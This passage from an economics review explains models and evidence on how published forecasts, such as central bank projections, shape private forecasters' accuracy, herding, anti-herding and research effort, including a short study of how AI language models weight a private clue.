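L is the average squared distance between a person's forecast and everyone else's, and r, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. The payoff depends on whether a person's L is smaller than other people's, so the gains and losses from matching add up to zero across the group. Morris and Shin therefore judge the group by accuracy alone.

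The forecast that maximises this payoff is a mixture of two expectations:

a = (1 − r) × expected outcome + r × expected average forecast

To find the second expectation, suppose that everyone else puts a weight of k on their private estimate and 1 − k on y. Private errors cancel in a large group, so the average forecast is kθ + (1 − k)y. Substituting gives

a = (1 − r + rk) × expected outcome + r(1 − k) × y

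By Bayes' rule, the expected outcome is (αy + βx) ÷ (α + β). The total weight on x is therefore (1 − r + rk) × β ÷ (α + β). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives (1 − r)β ÷ (α + (1 − r)β), and the forecast is

a = (αy + (1 − r)βx) ÷ (α + (1 − r)β)

This is the Bayesian mixture with β multiplied by 1 − r. Someone with r = 0.5 forecasts as if her private information were half as precise as it is.

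The published forecast gets extra weight because everybody knows everybody has seen it. Suppose the panel member thinks inflation will be 2.2% and sees an equally precise projection of 2.5%. Her best estimate is then 2.35%. She expects other people's private estimates to average 2.35% too, but they have also seen the projection, so she expects their best estimates to average 2.425%. Their guesses about one another should be even closer to 2.5%. With r = 0.5, she publishes 2.4%, although her best estimate is still 2.35%.

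Each person's expected squared error, which Morris and Shin use as the measure of loss, is

loss = (α + (1 − r)²β) ÷ (α + (1 − r)β)²

It has two parts, as in the identity that links individual error, dispersion and consensus error. The table sets α and β to 1.

| | Weight on published forecast | Individual error | Dispersion | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
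| Published, r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Published, r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Published, r = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.835 | 0.008 | 0.826 |

With r = 0.5, the wish to match raises individual error modestly, from 0.5 to 0.556, which is still well below the error of 1 with no published forecast. The consensus error rises more, from 0.25 to 0.444, and would be zero without publication.

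In small groups, too, overweighting raises consensus error more than individual error. In the earlier example of ten forecasters and an authority four times as precise as each of them, r = 0.5 would raise the authority's weight from 0.8 to 0.89. Individual error would rise from 0.80 to 0.84, and consensus error from 0.66 to 0.80. Morris and Shin note that someone who cares about the average wants people to put little weight on the public signal when the group is large, so overweighting does more harm by that standard.

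### When a better published forecast does harm

Morris and Shin's best-known result is that making the published forecast more precise can increase the loss. This caused some alarm about central bank openness. Extra precision has a direct benefit, but it also leads people to put more weight on a number that they already overweight. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is positive, meaning that extra precision does harm, only if

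α ÷ β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is positive only when r is above a half, which means people care more about matching each other than about being right. Its maximum is 1/8, at r = 0.75, so the condition can hold only if the published forecast has more than eight times the error variance of one person's private estimate. The next table shows this worst case, with r = 0.75 and β = 1.

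| Precision of published forecast (α) | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Individual error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

At α = 1/8, people give a very poor forecast three times the weight it deserves, and their error rises from 1 to 1.33. The error falls as α increases, returning to 1 at α = 0.5. Above that, people do better than if nothing had been published. In general, publishing the forecast reduces error when α exceeds β(2r − 1), which is always less than β.

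Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank's information could be eight times as noisy as one person's, given its resources and Romer and Romer's evidence on the Fed. The later decline in the Fed's advantage does little to weaken his reply. In Chudik and Martínez García's data, the Fed was about as accurate as the Blue Chip average, which is usually more accurate than a typical forecaster in it. His reply is therefore convincing for individual accuracy within the model. It is less convincing for people who use the consensus, because the consensus error in the table is still 0.64 when the published forecast is as precise as a private one, compared with zero when nothing is published.

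That zero depends on forecasters making independent errors, which real forecasters do not. In a 2006 reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but added that when r is close to 1, a published forecast may have to be fairly precise to do better than publishing nothing. At r = 0.9, it needs at least 80% of the precision of a private forecast. They then considered correlated errors, such as those caused by mistaken conventional wisdom.

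In their example, two people's private estimates share an error z. The central bank has one signal that also contains z and another that does not. It can publish its best combination of the two, or only the independent signal. If z is as large in the first signal as the independent error is in the second, the combination has an error variance of 0.5, half that of the independent signal. Yet with r = 0.5, people's expected squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes the combination and 0.347 if it publishes only the independent signal.

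The wish to match explains almost none of this difference, since the gap is practically the same when r is zero, with losses of 0.375 and 0.333. The combination is less useful because it repeats an error that people have already made, while the independent signal helps to correct it. Svensson replied in a footnote that the bank's exposure to z should be half as large, for instance because the bank collects and averages private estimates. In that case everyone copies the bank, and publishing the combination is clearly better, with a loss of 0.2.

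Morris and colleagues also worried that a central bank could learn less from the markets and surveys it watches for signs of where the economy is going. The more closely people follow the bank's view, the more markets and surveys will reflect that view.

### A bank that also acts

A central bank can act on what it knows without publishing it. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2011), James and Lawler added a policy instrument to Morris and Shin's model and concluded that the bank should disclose nothing, whatever the value of r.

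For example, when α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the bank receives a signal of a shock to the economy and sets its policy to offset half of the shock it indicates. People know this rule but not the signal, so each responds to half of their own private estimate. The remaining error is half the bank's error plus half the person's, with a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible with the two signals. Secrecy helps because it leaves people without a common signal to coordinate on. If the bank publishes its signal, people anticipate its policy and allow for it, and the loss returns to 0.556.

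James and Lawler list several assumptions that may fail: that the bank is the only source of public information, that it can change policy without any downside, and that it has a single objective. If a real central bank kept quiet, people would converge on some other public number, such as a forecast from the International Monetary Fund. The argument also requires the publisher to have power over the outcome, which most forecasting organisations lack.

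### Who has a reason to match

An economist whose employer judges her only by the size of her errors has an r of zero. Morris and Shin's formula then becomes Bayes' rule, and their mechanism no longer applies. She may still anchor, since paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in the wheel experiment, and she may still join a cascade when she has to give a yes-or-no answer. Her forecasts can also make the consensus worse even when she gives the published number the right weight, as in the example of ten forecasters.

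An r above zero is more plausible for forecasters who publish under their own names and whose clients compare them, because they may lose clients if they alone are wrong. Morris and Shin's model fits them only roughly, since its forecasters always want to be close to the average, while someone protecting a reputation mainly fears a conspicuous mistake and may be glad to stand alone when right. Campbell and Sharpe cite a 2006 model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen in which forecasters may choose to give too little weight to their private information and too much to what everyone knows. A contest that rewards only the winner has the opposite effect, because people who gain by differing respond more strongly to their private information, as Angeletos and Pavan (2007) show in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*.

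The model fits traders and companies even better, because matching others is part of their business. A trader who plans to sell next month needs to know what other traders will pay, and a company setting its prices has to consider what its competitors will charge. Evidence that markets overreact to a central bank's statements is therefore weak evidence that economists give its projections too much weight in their own forecasts.

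It is hard to distinguish these motives using past forecasts alone. If the published number and a forecaster's own research are equally precise, a weight of two-thirds on the published number could mean that she has an r of 0.5, that she is anchoring, or that she cares only about accuracy but underrates her own research. The regression of errors on distances has a slope of −0.5 in all three cases. Changing what forecasters are paid for would help distinguish them. If the excess weight disappears when forecasters are paid only for accuracy and nobody can see who made which forecast, they had wanted to match one another. If it remains, the likelier causes are anchoring and too little confidence in their own work.

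## The view that published forecasts discourage independent research

Some forecasters may not gather their own information when a decent forecast has already been published, because gathering it takes work. This differs from anchoring, joining a cascade or wanting to match others, where the forecaster already has private information but makes too little use of it.

### Buying precision

In the simplest model, a forecaster sees a published forecast with precision α and can buy private precision β at a cost of c per unit. Her remaining error variance is one divided by her total precision, so she minimises

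1 ÷ (α + β) + c × β

One more unit of precision reduces her error variance by about 1 ÷ (α + β)², and she keeps buying until this equals c. Her total precision is then 1 ÷ √c, which gives

β = 1 ÷ √c − α

or zero if α is larger than 1 ÷ √c. Each unit of public precision replaces one unit of private precision. Her forecast is exactly as accurate as before until she has stopped doing research altogether.

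The table sets c at 0.04 and assumes ten forecasters whose research errors are independent.

| Precision of published forecast (α) | Private precision each buys (β) | Research cost each | Individual error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

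When α is 3, each forecaster puts a weight of 0.6 on the published forecast. Its error contributes 0.6² ÷ 3 = 0.12 to the consensus error, while errors in their own research contribute only 0.008. Once α reaches 5, nobody does research and all ten publish the same number. The consensus regains its original accuracy only when α reaches 50, the combined precision of the research the ten would have done if nothing had been published.

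Some of this damage would occur even if research continued, because the forecasters share the published forecast's error. If all ten still bought 5 units when α was 3, the consensus error would be 0.055. The drop in research raises it to 0.128. With less research, even a reader who knew the weights and combined the published forecast with the ten private estimates in the best way would have an error of 0.043, more than twice the original 0.02.

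Publication also saves effort. When α is 3, each forecaster spends 0.12 less effort, so the group saves 1.2, while the consensus error rises by 0.108. If one person relied on the consensus and cared about its squared error as much as each forecaster cares about her own, the saving would easily outweigh the harm. If twelve such people relied on it, the harm would outweigh the saving, and consensus forecasts of inflation have far more than twelve readers.

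The one-for-one replacement depends on each unit of research costing the same, which makes sense if a forecaster can always buy another independent source of the same quality and price. If good sources run out, each extra unit costs more than the last. If research costs 0.004 × β², for example, forecasters also buy 5 units when nothing is published. When α is 3, they still buy 3.2 units, their individual error falls to 0.16, and the consensus error rises only to 0.086. Many professionals also do research for other reasons, such as advising clients, and would presumably keep doing it.

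### Whether the savings outweigh the losses

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, added research costs to Morris and Shin's model, in which people also want to match one another. The amount of research becomes

β = 1 ÷ √c − α ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the weight on matching. If r is 0.5, each unit of public precision replaces two units of private precision, because the published forecast also helps people predict one another. With c = 0.04 and α = 3, nobody does research, and each person's squared error rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

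The group is still better off by Colombo and Femminis's measure, which is 1 − r times the squared error, plus the cost of research. It leaves out the gains and losses from matching because they cancel out across the group. The total falls from 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3 to 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17. People had been doing too much research, partly because each was trying to get closer to the average than the others, which they cannot all do. Colombo and Femminis prove that, as long as people still do some research, more precise public information makes the group better off if it costs less per unit than private information.

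Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, showed that this result requires a constant unit cost. If each additional unit costs more than the last, a more precise published forecast leads people to cut their research by less, so they save less and the group can end up worse off. When the cost rises with the square of precision, this can happen only if r is above 0.75. Steeper costs bring the threshold closer to 0.5, the threshold in Morris and Shin's original model. The disagreement therefore concerns only people who care more about matching others than about being right. Both papers also count only the forecasters' own payoffs, leaving out the effects on everyone who relies on the consensus.

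### Research and market prices

Economists who study financial markets disagree for a similar reason. In 2004 the ECB policymaker Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa warned that markets could become "lazy" if they were told everything in advance. *Listening Without Understanding* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2007) examined this danger using a model by the economist Douglas Diamond. In the model, traders exchange an asset whose payout depends on future interest rates. They all see a free signal from the central bank, and each can buy a private signal. They also learn from the price, because informed traders push it towards the payout, but random changes in the asset's supply make the price a less reliable guide.

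In this market, a public signal can remove more information than it adds, because traders who stop doing research also make the price less informative for everyone else. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, illustrate the model with one set of values. In this example, every trader buys a private signal until public precision reaches 0.27, and none does once it reaches 0.77. Over that range, the average trader gains 0.5 units of public precision but loses 0.5 units of private precision and another 0.5 units that came from the price. The variance of the gap between price and payout rises from 1.41 to 2.14, and falls back to 1.41 only when public precision reaches 1.05.

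Kool and colleagues conclude that a central bank whose signal falls in this middle range should disclose less than it knows. In the example, a public signal with a precision of 0.7 does harm even though it is more precise than a private signal, which has a precision of 0.5. Svensson's defence of openness, that a central bank is unlikely to know much less than one private person, therefore does not answer this objection.

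Diamond himself, writing about companies, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a company should publish enough to end private research, because one free signal spares many traders the cost of finding out the same thing. He counted only the traders' welfare, and in his model a less accurate price harms nobody else. Kool and colleagues reply that interest rates also guide the decisions of households and businesses. The economists Itay Goldstein and Liyan Yang also conclude, in their 2017 review *Information Disclosure in Financial Markets*, that disclosure can crowd out private research, and that its overall effect on the market depends on how traders acquire information.

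### When the central bank acts on its information

A central bank usually tries to change the inflation it forecasts. Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, shows that disclosure can then lead to more research. In his model, inflation depends on an economic shock and policy. The bank receives a signal of the shock and sets policy in response, and a forecaster decides how much to spend on a signal of her own.

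Suppose that what everyone already knows about the shock has a precision of 1, the bank's signal also has a precision of 1, and research costs 0.04 per unit. If the bank takes no action, the forecaster buys 4 units of precision when the signal is secret and 3 when it is public, as in the simplest model. If the bank instead tries to offset the entire shock it estimates, she buys 1.5 units when the signal is secret and 3 when it is public, so publication doubles her research.

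This happens because policy based on the secret signal removes about half of the shock on average, which makes knowing the size of the shock less useful. Once the bank publishes its signal, the forecaster can work out the policy response and allow for it. Any remaining uncertainty about the shock then feeds fully into her forecast error, so she gains more from researching it. When policy reinforces shocks, publication never increases research. Central banks with inflation targets mostly try to offset shocks, so even in theory, publication could either increase or reduce research on inflation.

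### A laboratory market

Middeldorp and Rosenkranz tested the Diamond model with six groups of 16 to 20 people, almost all of them students at Utrecht University. Each group traded for 25 rounds, and the analysis leaves out the first five. The asset's payout varied randomly around 200, with a standard deviation of 70. Everyone received a free public signal, and the standard deviation of its error changed from round to round. For 120 units of play money, about 1% of the expected value of their assets, participants could also buy a private signal with a standard deviation of 40. They then traded for 150 seconds.

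| Standard deviation of public signal | Participants buying a private signal (median) | Average error of public information | Average error of market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69.4% | 44.1 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 52.5% | 22.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 19.4% | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 19.9% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.8 | 9.7 |

Participants bought less information when the public signal was better, but the price usually became more accurate anyway. The exception was when the standard deviation fell from 30 to 10. Purchases dropped most sharply then, and the average price error rose from 15.7 to 19.1.

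Kool and colleagues' theory predicts that increase, but the evidence for it is weak. Over all six sessions, the increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.54). It becomes significant when Middeldorp and Rosenkranz drop the one session in which it did not occur, but that is not an independent test. It is also significant in the three sessions with more experienced participants, but only for one of the study's two measures of the market price.

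The reduction in research also cannot explain most of the error. When the public estimate had a standard deviation of 10, participants could have priced the asset at that estimate and missed by 7.9 on average, but the market price missed by 19.1. Perfectly combining the public estimate with the private signals that participants bought would have given an average error of about 9 at a standard deviation of 30, and about 7 at 10. The group therefore had slightly better information in the rounds with a standard deviation of 10, even though its price was less accurate in them. The random supply of the asset probably contributed to the error, as did one session in which several active traders took a long time to understand the rules.

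### AI forecasters and a private clue

An AI system that extracts more from public records is in a similar position to a forecaster who receives a better published forecast, because both have less error left for an independent clue to remove. If the clue has an error variance of 0.49, halving the error variance left after public analysis, from 1 to 0.5, reduces the correct weight on the clue from 0.67 to 0.51. The clue's value, measured by the error variance it removes, drops from 0.67 to 0.25, so the incentive to pay for a clue falls faster than the weight on it.

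Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, measured how much weight two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, gave to a prediction in their prompt. Both models forecast the next earnings surprise in 50 anonymous cases, each based on one company's real accounts at one date. The prompt included a fictional research note that predicted a surprise of either −0.8 or +0.8 and stated its typical error. Shimao calculated the weight by dividing the difference between a model's forecasts under the two versions of the note by 1.6, the gap between the two predictions. He repeated the test with the company's past stock returns added, making 1,200 calls in all.

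| Public information | GPT-5.2 response | GPT-6.1 Sol response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 0.705 | 0.684 | −0.022 |
| Accounts and past returns | 0.749 | 0.707 | −0.042 |

When given past returns, the newer model responded about 6% less to the clue than the older one, and it responded less in 42 of the 50 cases. The gap between the models nearly doubled when Shimao added the returns, and the 95% confidence interval for this change excludes zero. But both models responded more to the clue when they had more public data, the opposite of what we would expect if public data simply substituted for the clue. The returns also did not improve a separate statistical forecast of the same earnings. In an earlier test on 20 other cases, most of the gap remained when Shimao swapped in another company's returns. The newer model may therefore respond less for reasons other than better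 analysis of public data.

The models did adjust correctly when Shimao gave them artificial data with known statistical properties. Their weight on the clue fell from 0.67 with no useful public observations to 0.24 with twelve, as Bayes' rule requires. He also simulated a market in which traders adopt more capable AI. The precision of the new private information in prices fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when traders adopted the AI, and to 2.07 after they retrained their systems on the new prices. Prices became more useful to observers with weak tools, because they reflected analysis that those observers could not do themselves. The clue was free in all these tests, so they measure how much forecasters use private information but not how much they would pay to obtain it.

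### Little evidence from the field

There is little direct evidence on how much research professional forecasters do, because outsiders rarely see what a forecaster knows privately or what it cost to obtain. Forecast accuracy is a poor measure of research. Middeldorp found in a panel of 24 countries that greater central bank transparency was associated with more accurate interest rate forecasts three months ahead. But in the simplest model, forecasts also become more accurate when α rises from 5 to 10, even though nobody does any research. Figures on how many economists banks employ to forecast inflation, or how much they spend on data, would be more informative than accuracy if they covered the years before and after a central bank began publishing projections.

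Agreement between forecasters is more indirect evidence. Nieto-Barthaburu cites a 2010 study by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann, who found that professional forecasts of US growth and inflation differ very little at short horizons. Patton and Timmermann inferred that the forecasters have essentially no private information, and that their larger differences at long horizons come from different models or prior beliefs. Published forecasts could have discouraged the forecasters' research, but so could a central bank that keeps inflation stable. In the example of a bank that offsets shocks, the policy cuts research from 4 units to 1.5 even when the bank publishes nothing.

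## The view that forecasters keep their distance from published figures

Many real forecasters gain by standing out, unlike those in Morris and Shin's model, who gain by being close to one another. The Wall Street Journal devotes an article to the most accurate participant in its survey, and the publisher of the Blue Chip survey honours its winner at an annual dinner. An economist who wants that attention has little reason to repeat a published figure, even if she believes it, because many other forecasters will be close to it.

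### Why a forecaster might want to differ

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that all forecasters have the same information. They also assume that employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which goes to whoever forecasts the outcome exactly. If several forecasters do, they share the publicity.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. They care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those who forecast correctly. If everyone forecasts 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 25 of them forecast 1%, 50 forecast 2% and 25 forecast 3%, because every forecast then has the same expected share of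 publicity. They appear to disagree, although they all hold the same beliefs about growth. The average forecast is still 2%, with an expected squared error of 0.5, but the average expected squared error of the individual forecasts has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

In the model, forecasts cluster more tightly when accuracy also affects pay, and the forecasters who gain most from publicity make the most unusual predictions. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 Blue Chip forecasts of US growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who depend most on publicity, tended to be furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies tended to be closest. This fits the model, though independent forecasters may also have used different methods.

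Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, add private information. In their contest, a very large number of people forecast at the same time and the closest wins. As before, let y be the published forecast, with precision α, and x an entrant's private estimate, with precision β. Her best estimate b is the Bayesian mixture of the two. Suppose that her rivals put a weight of k on their private estimates. If the outcome is a, their forecasts centre on ka + (1 − k)y, with a variance of k² ÷ β. She wants a forecast that is likely to be right but that few rivals share, so she chooses the a that maximises

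−(α + β)(a − b)² ÷ 2 + β(1 − k)²(a − y)² ÷ 2k²

The first term measures how likely she is to be right and the second how few rivals she would share the prize with. A small step away from b barely changes the first term, because b is at the top of the curve, but it immediately reduces the number of rivals, who cluster around y. She therefore goes past her best estimate, away from the published forecast. In equilibrium everyone uses the same k, which gives αk² + βk = β, or

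k = (√(β² + 4αβ) − β) ÷ 2α

When the private estimate and the published forecast are equally precise, k, the weight on the private estimate, is 0.618, while a weight of 0.5 would give the most accurate forecast. An economist with a private estimate of 3% who sees a published forecast of 2% would submit 2.62% instead of 2.5%.

### Reasons to stay close

Concern for her reputation can shift the same economist's forecast in the opposite direction. In a second model, Ottaviani and Sørensen suppose that clients judge how well informed she is by inferring her private estimate from her forecast and comparing it with the outcome. If she honestly publishes 2.5%, they will infer a private estimate of 3%. But she expects the outcome to be 2.5%, so she would look better informed if they inferred 2.5%. To achieve that, she publishes 2.25%, halving the weight on her private estimate.

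Clients who understand this incentive will allow for it, so forecasters can credibly convey only rough information, such as whether their private estimate is above or below the published figure. Their forecasts are then no longer biased towards that figure, but they are less accurate than honest ones. The incentive can also reverse if forecasters know how good they are. Well-informed forecasters have reason to depart further from common knowledge, so a bold forecast can signal ability.

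The evidence on stock analysts is just as divided. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which analysts exaggerated their differences from what was publicly known. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* looks at mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of competing analysts, and finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

### A test for herding

The standard test for herding and anti-herding, which dates from 2006, compares each forecast with a reference forecast and the outcome. It averages the probability that a forecast above the reference is too high and the probability that a forecast below it is too low. This average, S, is 0.5 if forecasts are unbiased, lower if forecasters herd and higher if they anti-herd.

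For example, suppose the reference forecast is 2%, and an economist thinks every outcome between 2% and 4% is equally likely. Her best estimate is 3%, which has a 50% chance of being too high. If she herds and publishes 2.8%, that chance falls to 40%. If she anti-herds and publishes 3.2%, it rises to 60%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the reference.

Averaging the two probabilities protects the test against shocks that affect everyone. In an unexpected recession, honest growth forecasts above the reference might be too high 70% of the time, and those below it too low only 30% of the time, but the average is still 50%. The test still requires honest forecasts to be equally likely to be too high or too low, as Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann note in a study of housing forecasts.

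### Private forecasts and the IMF and OECD

Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?*, applied this test using the forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each publish twice a year. The private forecasts come from a monthly survey by the firm Consensus Economics, which names the participants and prints the latest IMF and OECD figures beside theirs. The private forecasts cover growth, inflation, government budget balances and current account balances (roughly, a country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world) in the G7 group of large advanced economies.

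The estimates come from Zimmermann (2012), the dissertation version of the study. The data run from 1989 to 2010, though some series start later, and include only private forecasts from the first survey after each IMF or OECD release, about two weeks later.

| S for the G7 | IMF, current year | OECD, current year | IMF, next year | OECD, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
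| Inflation | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Budget balance | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Current account | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All four | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Seven countries and four variables give 28 cases for each organisation. In the current-year forecasts, Zimmermann found significant anti-herding relative to the IMF in 23 cases and relative to the OECD in 18. Herding appeared in only two cases, French inflation (0.36) and the German current account (0.43), both relative to the OECD.

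These values are about as large as a contest could produce. If everyone used Ottaviani and Sørensen's k, S would be 0.57 when the published forecast is as precise as a private estimate, and 0.64 when it is four times as precise. But other behaviour could produce the same values.

### Newer data, overconfidence or strategy

Private forecasters may have newer data than the IMF had, which would explain why their forecasts differ from the IMF's but not why S is above 0.5. An economist who sees oil prices jump after the IMF has finished its forecast should predict higher inflation than the IMF. If she gives the news the right weight, her forecast will still be too high half the time and too low the other half.

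S can rise if forecasters overreact to newer data or are slow to read the published forecast. A forecaster who ignored the IMF's forecast and published an equally precise estimate of her own would produce an S of 0.75, even if she had no wish to be different. Two weeks may be too short for every bank to revise its forecast. Zimmermann found that S relative to the IMF fell from 0.60 in the first survey after a release to 0.57 in the second and 0.56 in the third. She concluded that forecasters avoid the IMF's figure while it is new, but S would also fall if they were slowly taking it into account.

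It is also unclear which figure the forecasters are avoiding. Timmermann (2007), in *An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that the IMF's forecasts performed about as well as the Consensus Economics average. If the two figures are usually close, a forecast that is too far from one will tend to be too far from the other. In a separate chapter on current account forecasts, Zimmermann also found anti-herding relative to the previous month's survey average. The forecasters may therefore have been trying to differ from their competitors rather than from the IMF.

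Some evidence points to overconfidence more than strategy. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individuals revise their forecasts too much, including people who do not call themselves professional forecasters and presumably gain less from publicity. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1997 analysis by the economist Tom Stark which suggests that forecasters in an anonymous survey behave as if they had similar incentives to named forecasters, even though anonymity should remove the reward for standing out. They may be submitting the forecasts they have already given their clients.

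Results also depend on whether forecasters could have seen the figure they are compared with. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied exchange rate forecasts up to 2024. When they compared forecasters' revisions with the consensus of the same month, 86% of cases suggested herding. When they used an earlier consensus, which forecasters could have known, 44% did. Tests based on forecast errors leaned towards anti-herding, but Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to different views, noise and overreaction.

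The G7 results therefore show that private forecasts were typically too far from the IMF's and OECD's, but not that forecasters intended this. The differences between industries in the Blue Chip survey are better evidence of a motive.

### The cost to the forecaster

Moderate anti-herding may reduce accuracy only slightly. If the errors in a forecaster's best estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an S of 0.60 corresponds to publishing a number about 0.25 points beyond her best estimate. That raises her expected squared error by about 6%. The average increase is larger if the same S comes from a few forecasters who exaggerate a lot while the rest publish their best estimates.

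Zimmermann found that forecasters with a higher S tended to make larger errors in current account forecasts. This relationship was significant in seven of nine regressions for the current year, but in only three of nine for the following year. The relationship may not be causal, since forecasters with poor information who trust it too much will have both a high S and large errors.

Comparing individual forecasters with the consensus gives larger estimates of the accuracy lost. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, used economists' forecasts of the official figures for US growth in the quarter that had just ended, which they gave to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. Pedersen treated each economist's distance from the median forecast as personal judgement. Only 19% of economists were more accurate than the median for the first official estimate, 12% for the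 second and 24% for the third.

But the median is made from these judgements, and it is accurate partly because individual errors cancel out, which they could not do if everyone had copied the same number. Pedersen's result therefore shows that most economists would have gained by copying the others, but it doesn't show that their judgement was worthless. The economists also couldn't see the final median when they made their forecasts, although Pedersen argues that they could have estimated it from forecasts published elsewhere.

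The Blue Chip data show a similar gap at a longer horizon. Laster and colleagues compared 38 firms' forecasts of the following year's growth with the consensus. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the firms, and its root mean squared error was 22% below the average firm's. Four firms beat the consensus between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods, so luck probably explains much of their success.

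### The benefit to the consensus

Departures from a published forecast can improve the average, depending on what information they contain. In the example of 100 forecasters with identical information, the high and low forecasts cancel out, and the consensus is no better than if everyone had said 2%. When forecasters have private information, honest forecasts rely too heavily on the information everyone shares, and exaggerating the private information can correct this.

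This effect can be large. In the example of the ten forecasters and their more precise authority, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula raises the weight on each private estimate from 0.2 to 0.39, although the formula strictly applies only to very large contests.

| Weight on private estimate | Individual error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (honest) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.39 (contest) | 0.98 | 0.43 |
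| 0.71 (best for the consensus) | 2.12 | 0.29 |

The contest makes each forecaster about 23% less accurate but cuts the error of their average by about a third. The benefit is smaller when forecasters make similar mistakes. If their private errors have a correlation of 0.25, the consensus error still falls, from 0.69 to 0.57. Someone who relies on a single forecaster would still prefer her to be honest, unless they know how much she exaggerates and can correct for it.

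## Whether central bank projections made private forecasts closer together and more accurate

Central banks began publishing projections in different years, so economists can compare private forecasts in countries where publication had started with those in countries where it had not. The four views imply different results. If projections inform other forecasters, private forecasts should become closer together and more accurate. If forecasters give projections too much weight, or do less research because of them, forecasts should become closer together but the consensus may become less accurate. If forecasters deliberately keep their forecasts away from the published figure, the spread between forecasts should narrow little or even widen.

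### Comparing countries

Most of the studies estimate some version of

log of dispersion (or of error) = country effect + time effect + b × publication + controls + residual

Publication is 1 if the central bank publishes a projection and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for lasting differences, such as inflation being harder to forecast in Turkey than in Switzerland. The time effect accounts for news that all the countries share. Researchers run the regression once for dispersion and once for error.

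Suppose the spread of inflation forecasts falls from 1.0 to 0.6 points in a country whose central bank starts publishing, and from 0.8 to 0.6 points in a country whose central bank doesn't. The second country's spread fell by 25%. The same percentage fall would have taken the first country's spread to 0.75 points, but it reached 0.6, which is 20% lower. The estimated effect of publication is that 20% reduction, and b is the log of 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or −0.22.

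This assumes that the first country's spread would otherwise have fallen by 25% too, which may be wrong because central banks choose when to publish. Many started publishing in the 1990s and 2000s, often while inflation was becoming lower and steadier. Steady inflation is easy to forecast whether or not anyone publishes a projection, so b may include the effect of steadier inflation. Researchers therefore control for how variable inflation has been, but these controls are imperfect.

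Another problem is that the comparison group includes countries that already publish projections. If forecasters in New Zealand were still learning to use their central bank's projections when Norway's central bank began publishing, the regression would count New Zealand's improvement as part of the trend expected in Norway without publication. This would make Norway's projections look less useful than they were.

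### Conflicting results

In *The role of central bank transparency for guiding private sector forecasts*, Eijffinger, Ehrmann and Fratzscher studied 12 advanced economies and found that central bank openness brought professional forecasts noticeably closer together. Announcing a numerical inflation objective and publishing inflation and output forecasts each had this effect. Each further step towards openness made less difference than the one before.

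Naszodi, Csavas and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effect of Transparency of Survey Forecasts*, doubted the method, and they set out their objections in a VoxEU column. One objection is that a correlation between openness and good forecasts in the same month does not show which caused which. Another is that forecasts made in successive months overlap. One-year forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of surprises, so their errors are nearly the same, and treating them as separate evidence overstates the certainty of the results. They also argued that the earlier regressions combined country effects with past values of the outcome in a way that biases the estimates.

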